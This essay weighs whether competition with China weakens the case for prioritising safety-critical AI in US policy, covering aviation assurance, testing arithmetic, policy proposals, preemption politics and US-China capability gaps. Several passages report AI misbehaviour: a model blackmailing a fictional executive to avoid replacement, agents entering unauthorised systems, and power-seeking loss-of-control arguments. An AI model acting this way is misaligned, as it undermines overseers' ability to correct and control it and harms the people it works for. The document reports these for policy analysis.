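# Does competition with China change the case for putting safety-critical AI first in US policy?

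## What is safety-critical AI, and why would US policy put it first?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage to property or the environment. Aircraft, pacemakers, power grids, nuclear plants and weapons all contain such systems. Safety-critical AI is AI that engineers build for these systems or use inside them. Some people argue that US policy should put safety-critical AI first by favouring AI whose makers can demonstrate its reliability before anyone depends on it, even if general-purpose AI then advances more slowly. The most common reply, the China argument, is that China would gain the lead if the United States did this.

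Most of the reasons to put safety-critical AI first are unrelated to China. They start from an ordinary engineering practice that aviation has developed further than almost any other industry.

### Assurance and safety cases

Assurance is evidence, produced before and during use, that a system meets a stated standard of reliability and safety. High assurance means the standard is demanding. In US civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the standard. A manufacturer putting a new system on an airliner must show the FAA that the system does its intended job and that its failures will have tolerable effects. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* applies the same test to AI, so the developer must provide "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable".

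The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers classify each aircraft function by the worst effect of its failure: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none. Each class has a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must specify, review and test the function. The FAA also sets stricter requirements for scheduled passenger service than for experimental flights or small drones, and armed forces set their own thresholds.

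In many industries, developers present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For a camera system that reads runway signs for pilots, the top claim might be that misreadings that could put the aircraft on an occupied runway will happen less than once in a given number of operating hours. Narrower claims would cover the camera, the software, the weather in which the system works, and the crew's chance of catching a mistake. Each of these supporting claims would need its own tests or analysis. An airline that moved the same software to a different aircraft, or to airports with different signs, would need a new argument.

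### Why learned systems are hard to assure

Designers of conventional aircraft software start with requirements for the aircraft and derive requirements for the system, then for each component, and finally the code. At every step they can explain why the lower level satisfies the one above, so a reviewer can trace any line of code back to the reason it exists. The FAA points out that machine learning breaks this chain. A neural network that reads runway signs learns its behaviour from labelled pictures, and training produces a large set of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement that a person wrote. Nobody has specified what the network should do with a sign half covered in snow, and engineers can't tell what it will do by reading the weights. Engineers also normally list the ways a component can go wrong and trace the consequences of each, but the FAA warns that with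 a learned component they may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour at all.

Testing may not fill this gap, because the tests may not resemble service closely enough. A network that does well on pictures like those in its training set may do badly on others, and the developer chooses the test pictures before knowing everything the aircraft will encounter. The FAA therefore expects developers to consider the whole range of operating conditions over a product's life. Some of those conditions will change after approval. For example, an airport may replace its lighting, or an airline may open a route into a dustier climate.

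Updates make assurance harder still. Developers improve a learned system by retraining it on fresh data, which changes its weights, so the retrained version counts as a new system that needs its own evidence. The FAA would have every version go through assurance again, and it accepts that this limits how often a manufacturer can update. Systems that keep learning while in service have no fixed version to assess, and the agency treats their assurance as a research problem.

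Progress on these problems has been slow. Developers have fitted machine learning into the conventional aviation process only up to level C, for select applications such as runway sign classification, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Levels A and B cover functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft or kill people aboard. The same paper cites a review of certification methods which found that none suffices at every level, because mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and architectural restrictions each meet only some of the objectives. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. In August 2025, the committee expected to publish its machine learning guidelines in June 2026, but in early October 2026 they were still a draft, with a target date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted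 Engineering* (2026). A research report for the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers work that ended in 2024 and concludes that safe integration still requires significant advances in assurance and certification.

### How much testing proof would take

A short calculation shows why engineers cannot simply test a learned system until they trust it. If the system fails at a steady average rate of p failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−pt). That chance falls to 5% when t = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. A system with a failure rate of p or higher would survive a test of that length at most one time in twenty. In that sense, a test of 3/p hours without a failure gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below p.

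For a rate of one failure in a million hours, 3/p is about three million failure-free hours. One unit running day and night would take 342 years to log them. The hours can be split among many units, as long as they all run the same software.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
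| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The rule assumes a constant failure rate, with each hour independent of the others. It assumes test conditions that match real use, testers who notice every failure, and software that stays the same throughout. It also assumes that nobody has other evidence about the system and that no failure occurs. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Most of these assumptions make a learned system look more reliable than it is, since its test conditions tend to differ from real use and its developers keep changing it.

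The difficulty of proving software reliable by testing it is much older than modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once, and a tester with 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. The paper also examines a short cut in which engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend line implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

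Cars have a less demanding safety target, but showing that they meet it still takes a lot of driving. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car does better, and that a change to the code would invalidate the record. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, puts the range at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim being tested, and concludes that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence. Robotaxi fleets have grown since then, so the miles accumulate faster, but the number required has not changed.

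Airliners nonetheless fly with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. Regulators accept it because they have evidence besides testing, including the requirements, the reviews and the traceable code. Such prior evidence can shorten a test considerably. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method for calculating how many more failure-free miles a vehicle must drive, given the confidence engineers already have in it. Training a learned system does not produce this kind of evidence, so its tests are harder to shorten. One partial substitute is run-time assurance, in which a simpler, conventionally certified monitor checks the learned component and hands control to a backup if the component leaves its safe limits.

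### Three versions of the proposal

People who want high-assurance AI to come first ask government for quite different things.

(a) The mildest version is an assurance requirement, under which anyone who uses AI in a high-consequence setting must first show that it is reliable enough for that setting. Government would act mainly through existing regulators. The FAA, for example, intends to rely on existing aviation rules wherever they prove adequate, let companies gain experience where failure does little harm, and allow AI into more critical functions as methods improve. Because the requirement depends on how the AI is used, a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have to show the FAA anything until someone wants to use the chatbot in an aircraft.

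(b) A research and procurement programme would instead direct public money to high-assurance AI without restricting private developers. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy organisation, Kraprayoon (2025) asks the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to name assurance and security among the government's AI research priorities. The NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would then lead a consortium of government bodies, companies and universities. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems, and the companies would keep the commercial rights to the results.

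The sums are small by industry standards. A fellowship for young researchers and a budget for fast grants would together cost about $40 million a year, and Kraprayoon thinks agencies could begin by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security. The memo's only procurement proposal is advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a technology once someone develops it to an agreed specification.

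(c) A frontier gate would slow or block frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and have developers build controllable tools instead. The underlying concern is AGI, meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The fullest plan is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), written by a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He defines AGI by the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants to prevent that combination.

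Aguirre proposes that government start by measuring computing power. Developers would report the computation behind any model trained with more than 10^25 operations or run at more than 10^18 operations per second. Government would then cap training at 10^27 operations and running speed at 10^20 operations per second. As of March 2025, no model had reached the training cap. Makers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if no one proved them at fault. They could avoid this liability with a safety case showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise controllable. A regulator would also use safety cases to license models in tiers, and would require quantitative guarantees before development at the top tier.

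In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre calls the systems he would permit "Tool AI". He asks that each come with a probability of failure "and a reason to believe that number". He also proposes a government effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to develop secure chips, verifiably secure software and ways to prove, for instance, that an off-switch works. This effort overlaps with the research programme.

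The frontier gate covers different systems from the assurance requirement, so it is not simply a stricter form of it. Aguirre would leave self-driving cars under their present regulation and exempt them from the new liability because they are narrow systems, even though they are plainly safety-critical. His full scheme would apply to a frontier model in a research laboratory, even if it were connected to nothing that could crash. The two approaches can still use similar methods. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's procedure for approving new aircraft types to frontier models. A developer would need authorisation before a large training run, would agree requirements with the regulator during training, and could deploy the model only after experiments had shown that it met them. This is also a frontier gate, although it is meant to let safe models through and sets no cap on computation.

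### Reasons for priority that do not depend on China

The most familiar reason is that governments tend to demand evidence only after people have died. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* opens with this story and suggests that AI may be at a similar point. The parallel supports an assurance requirement, but only up to a point. The company could have run an existing toxicity test, whereas there is no accepted test for a neural network in a level A function. A strict requirement would in effect ban such networks until researchers develop a test, which is an argument for funding that research.

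Kraprayoon expects companies to fix the failures that lose them customers or bring lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a car that crashes, but to do much less in other areas. Research into why models acquire unexpected abilities is expensive and brings little immediate return. Protecting AI infrastructure against hostile states takes years, and firms may not coordinate on it without a clear demand. When many AI agents from different companies interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has much reason to prevent it. This standard public goods argument is fairly strong, but it justifies public spending and does not by itself justify limits on anyone. Kraprayoon adds that only 32% of Americans trust AI, according to recent polling, and that distrust slows adoption.

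The third reason is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Aguirre argues that a system that pursues goals competently will tend to acquire power, because power is useful for almost any goal. He adds that AGI would be able to design better versions of itself, and that competition would push its owners to let it. People would then be supervising a system whose work is too fast and too complex for them to follow. He compares them to a chief executive whose whole staff operates at a hundred times his speed. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems that nobody had authorised them to enter, a concrete example of the problem on a far smaller scale than Aguirre describes.

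The strength of this argument depends on its last step. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", but he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than real mathematics and that a different kind of AI might have provable safety properties. His case can survive this concession because he also argues from an asymmetry. A society that waits can still have AGI later if it turns out to be safe and useful, but a society that rushes cannot undo AGI that turns out to be uncontrollable. He admits that waiting would delay cures for diseases, and readers who think loss of control very unlikely will not think the delay is justified. The asymmetry also assumes that waiting is possible, which people who cite competition with China deny.

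### Would more capable AI be more reliable anyway?

The main objection that does not involve China is that general capability may improve reliability. If so, a policy that slows general-purpose AI for safety's sake also slows progress that would make AI safe. Some evidence supports this objection. The latest standards for aircraft collision avoidance replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models that engineers developed through machine learning, and the FAA expects AI to find warning signs in flight data that conventional analysis misses. Aguirre himself relies on AI to write proofs about software. A machine-written proof that a controller can never exceed a certain limit would quickly settle a question that, according to the table above, would take centuries of testing.

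Part of the objection confuses reliability with evidence of reliability. A more capable system may well fail less often, but the 3/p hours of testing depend on the failure rate its maker wants to claim, and a lower rate takes longer to demonstrate. Rapid progress also shortens the life of each version, and the count of test hours restarts with the next one. Mathematical proof avoids the need to count hours, but only for properties that someone can state exactly. An engineer can define what it means for a controller to stay below a given speed, but nobody has an exact definition of a runway sign as it appears in a camera image, which is why developers trained a network to recognise one.

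The best tools for assurance may still come from frontier AI. That is little problem for an assurance requirement, which doesn't restrict frontier development, and a research programme could fund the tools. It is a bigger problem for the frontier gate. Aguirre answers that much of the most useful AI is narrow and would fit comfortably under his caps, and that a system that writes proofs does not need to act on its own. But he also says that in 2025 such proofs were feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties. His answer assumes that capped systems will eventually be able to write proofs for the complicated software in an aircraft or a power grid, which nobody has yet shown.

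## How does the argument from competition with China run?

People who make the China argument mostly accept that unreliable AI can do harm. They deny that the United States can afford to deal with that harm by moving more slowly. Politicians tend to compress the argument into a sentence, but it has four premises:

1. Putting safety first costs speed.
2. Lost speed costs the United States its lead over China.
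3. Losing the lead to China would be very bad.
4. That harm outweighs the risks that caution would remove.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. The premises also apply very differently to an assurance requirement, a research programme and a frontier gate. The next sections test each premise in turn.

### What caution costs

The fullest official statement of the argument is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and calls for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It also quotes Vice President J.D. Vance's earlier remark at a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, contrasted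 American entrepreneurial freedom with European command-and-control rules and warned that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

A month later, members of Congress questioned three witnesses about the trade-off at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, called safety and speed "conflicting values" and asked whether too much weight on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," said Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disagreed. He said seat belts and airbags had enlarged the market for cars, and that so far he saw no trade-off in AI either. But when a Democrat later asked him about mandatory outside checks for high-risk uses, Clark acknowledged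 that it was difficult to weigh safety against moving as fast as possible, and said it was too early to decide because nobody had agreed on the tests.

A frontier gate slows AI development by design, since Aguirre's caps are meant to stop developers from training larger models. An assurance requirement slows only the adoption of AI in cockpits, hospitals and weapons. A research programme on the scale Kraprayoon proposes would cause almost no delay, and the results might help companies sell to cautious customers.

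### From lost speed to a lost lead

Whether slowing down would lose the US its lead depends on which lead is at stake. A frontier gate would reduce the US lead in the capability of the best models. An assurance requirement could lose the country its lead in use by slowing diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday work across firms, public services and armed forces. People who worry about China have reason to care about diffusion too. The White House says in the Plan that the bottleneck may be "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, rather than a shortage of models. It blames slow adoption on complex regulation, distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. On this account, good standards would speed up adoption, while the wrong kind of regulation would slow it.

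Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, raised a different difficulty at the hearing. He told the House Select Committee that the relative speed of the two countries is what matters. The United States could keep its lead by slowing China down, mainly by denying it advanced chips, as well as by speeding up at home. Mahnken agreed that the government should try to slow China but doubted that export controls would be enough. If both are right, the United States can offset some of the speed it gives up for safety by slowing China. A delay would also have to be long relative to the US lead to use it up, and none of the witnesses estimated how much delay any particular safety rule would cause.

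### What losing would mean

The White House expects whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* quotes David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. Others fear the political effects of losing. Clark (2025) wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that AI built in authoritarian countries will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its engineers prefer.

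A more extreme version of the argument concerns AGI and superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made the same comparison before the House Select Committee. He predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. This version rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could dominate all rivals. If AI confers such an advantage, arriving a few months late might be as bad as never arriving, and almost any delay at the frontier looks reckless. Otherwise, a country that falls behind can catch up, as countries have done in most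 technologies.

This premise is therefore mainly an argument against a frontier gate. The case against an assurance requirement depends on how much the country would lose by using AI more slowly, above all in its armed forces.

Beall thought that talk of "the race" conflates two contests. In one, the United States and China compete for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, which he called the old game of great power politics with new pieces. The other, the race towards superintelligence, is "humanity against time", because people could lose control of the result whoever builds it. A country that finishes first with a system it cannot control has won nothing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to address both contests. He said, without offering evidence, that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He also said that no AI, American or Chinese, should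 be released until its makers know it is safe.

### Weighing one danger against another

Few people state the last premise, that losing to China would be worse than the accidents caution prevents. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, did so for the military in January 2026, when he wrote that moving too slowly carries more risk than imperfect alignment. More often the comparison is implicit. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) said the United States could falter in two ways. It could "take counsel of our fears and slow our momentum", or it could carelessly let China steal its innovations and data. He did not list a disaster caused by American AI. When members questioned him, he acknowledged such dangers but worried more that excessive caution about them would hold the country back. He also suspected, without giving evidence, that China was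 having no parallel conversation about risk.

A policy changes only the chances of Chinese dominance and uncontrolled AI, so the premise should not be read as a comparison of how bad the two would be. Even if both would be terrible, a safety rule does little harm if it barely affects who leads, and little good if it barely reduces accidents.

An assurance requirement does well in this comparison in most civilian settings. It prevents harms that engineers already know how to measure, and approving an airliner's AI system later would hardly decide the competition with China. Weapons are a harder case. For a frontier gate, the answer again depends mainly on how likely loss of control is.

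### Why a person who cares about safety can accept it

Some people accept the China argument because they take the dangers of AI seriously. They believe somebody will build very powerful AI fairly soon, whatever the United States does. If so, an American slowdown won't prevent the dangerous system and may only change who builds it. A developer in front can stop to test a worrying model and still be in front afterwards, whereas a developer that has fallen behind is tempted to skip the tests. On this view, a cautious country should want as large a lead as possible, because a lead gives it time to test.

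Clark made a version of this case, writing that winning the race is "necessary but not sufficient" because getting safety right is also necessary. He reported that Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, had tried in some test scenarios to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests. He wrote of this kind of risk that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He cited, as evidence that Chinese developers take less care, a test with 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. The May 2025 version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused to answer 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

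That difference is real, but it gives only modest support to claims about national character. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and Anthropic's own models still answered about half the questions. One company's model from 2025 is also little evidence of how the Chinese state or other Chinese laboratories would handle a system they themselves thought dangerous.

A more basic difficulty with the reserve argument is that a reserve of time helps only if somebody uses it. Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety has to say when the leader should slow down. Otherwise the argument becomes a reason to go faster at every stage. Beall did name a point, telling the House Select Committee that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors, and that government must be testing systems by then. He was also willing to consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable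 AI appeared imminent.

The argument also depends on American developers being more careful, and safety rules are one reason to expect this. It is therefore stronger against a long unilateral slowdown than against rules that make the leader more careful with little delay. Clark himself asked the government to expand its capacity to test models, tighten export controls and speed up adoption by federal agencies. He told the committee that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor, and that a country that neglected such problems would lose the race.

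### Reliability in the Action Plan

The White House used the race to argue for deregulation, but it also made reliability part of its strategy. The Plan calls for investment in interpretability (finding out why models do what they do), control (keeping them within limits) and robustness (making them work under unusual or hostile conditions). According to the passage, reproduced in the Insurance Journal (2025), developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever else "lives are at stake". The FAA has much the same difficulty with neural networks in aircraft.

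The Plan's remedy is a research programme led by DARPA, as Breaking Defense reported. This comes close to what Kraprayoon asks for. The White House also lists plans for an "evaluations ecosystem" to measure AI systems' performance, AI products with security designed in from the start, and a federal capacity to respond when AI fails. Under a separate item, government experts would evaluate frontier models for national security risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed that item. In it, the administration accepts that the most powerful systems may soon create new dangers, including help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

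Almost none of the Plan's safety items are binding. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, describes most of them as guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, although the firm's lawyers expected some new rules on national security grounds. Where adoption is slow, the White House wants a "try-first" culture, in which regulators set up places where companies can deploy AI quickly and share their results. An assurance requirement reverses that order, because the evidence has to come before the use. The Plan is good evidence that a government committed to the race can support a research programme, but not that it can support a requirement, and the Plan is incompatible with a gate.

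### The fight over state laws

In Washington, the argument has been used mainly against state AI laws. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so states have written their own. The administration and much of the industry want federal law to override them, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium that, according to LawAI, would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any law regulating AI. Cruz led the effort to pass a version in the Senate.

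At the House Select Committee hearing that June, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses whether the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws would hold the country back against China. Mahnken wanted to know the details first. Beall said that 5,000 pieces of state legislation would certainly slow American companies, but his ideal was federal safety rules combined with preemption. Clark also wanted a federal framework, and told another member that states should keep the option to act until there was one. Beall and Clark both warned that an accident with no rules in place could provoke far harsher regulation, and Beall cited nuclear power as the precedent. None of the witnesses endorsed a moratorium on its own, although the hearing was subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

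On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote is weak evidence about the China argument, because a senator could fully accept that argument and still object to blocking state laws with nothing to replace them. Later that month, in its Action Plan, the White House asked agencies to limit AI-related funding for states with burdensome rules, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

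Supporters then tried to attach preemption to a must-pass bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In May, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based on notices. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides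 state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

Much of the case for preemption would stand without China. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. His association counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Inconsistent rules may well be a burden, but a single strict rule could also remove the inconsistency. Only the further claim that a strict rule would give China the lead is a reason to keep the rule weak.

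### Speaker Johnson and the White House accord

In September 2026 a series of warnings from the heads of AI companies revived talk of a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson responded with the China argument. On 13 September he used it against regulation in general, telling CNN that "China will overlap" the United States if the government starts to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he used it against a moratorium, saying that with one "we will lose our edge to China" (WBOI, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). A reason to oppose a moratorium isn't automatically a reason to oppose an assurance requirement, which many people who reject a moratorium would accept.

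Johnson added that the laboratories did not need the government to tell them to slow down, and should do so if they wanted to. But a voluntary slowdown would set them back as much as a compulsory one of the same length. If that delay would give China the lead, he should have opposed both. His position makes more sense as a view about who should decide, which is a separate argument from the one about China.

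Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called on Congress to act immediately, in line with some industry leaders' comments about slowing down. Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, and Senator Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions that week, so the split did not fall neatly along party lines.

The White House settled on self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

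### After the November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On those figures, Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as Speaker. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. The law firm expects bills on frontier safety, some with support from both parties, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

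The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a tenth of the limit Aguirre proposes for training. An earlier draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June, would have overridden state laws for three years. The version introduced in July would stop states from adding new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Broadband Breakfast reported, Trahan proposed making the federal requirements a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text of her proposal by the end of November.

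Some of the worry about China has shifted to chip exports. Lau and colleagues found that members of both parties are pressing for tighter controls on them in the year-end defence bill. Such controls would affect Beall's relative velocity by slowing China, and Congress could pass them without loosening any safety rules at home.

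## How large is the US lead, and is China after the same thing?

The China argument depends on the assumption that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. That is hard to test without knowing how large the lead is and what it consists of. In 2026 the best American models were several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States had far more computing power to train and run models. It is much less clear whether the United States also leads in putting AI to use.

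### Months behind on models

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates that Chinese models are eight months behind, meaning that the best Chinese model now performs about as well as the best American model did eight months ago. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it roughly as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

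CAISI combined the results of many tests with a method borrowed from exam design. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated these numbers from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which put all the models on one scale. It could then find when an American model first reached the ability of a given Chinese one.

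DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, mainly because DeepSeek chose different tests. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, in competition mathematics. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language. PortBench is unpublished, so developers can't tune their models to it. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI works for one side in the competition, but it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

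Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a smaller gap. On its general index of capability, the best open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This is only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States, though people often quote it as the gap itself. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host Chinese models for these tests may run them at reduced quality.

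The best evidence on hacking ability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from February. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it matched one from the previous November. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models were catching up. However, nobody was defending the simulated networks, and AISI says its results can't be extended to other abilities. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber.

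### Kimi K3 and the trouble with rankings

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it was ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models.

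The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit known software flaws, while the strongest American models averaged 20 successes in 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The institutes used few benchmarks and call the results preliminary. Still, Kimi K3 could be level with the best American models at building web pages and far behind them at breaking into computers, so a headline about only one of these results would be misleading.

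Gaps stated in percentages are even harder to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the 3% figure from LiveBench scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model released in September and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. On Artificial Analysis's index, by contrast, the leading American model later scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A two-point difference could be a month's progress or a year's, depending on how quickly scores on that test are rising. Differences also shrink as every model approaches full marks, even if weaker developers haven't caught up on harder tasks.

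| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general index | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |

Some estimates fall outside this range. Graylin, a technology executive and a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, puts the gap at two to three months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, down from 12 to 14 months, but doesn't explain how anyone measured it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, also without showing a calculation. Four to eight months is the fairest reading of the 2026 measurements, with the higher figures coming from tests that developers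 hadn't seen. These measurements all compare released models, so the real gap is larger if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are.

### Computing power

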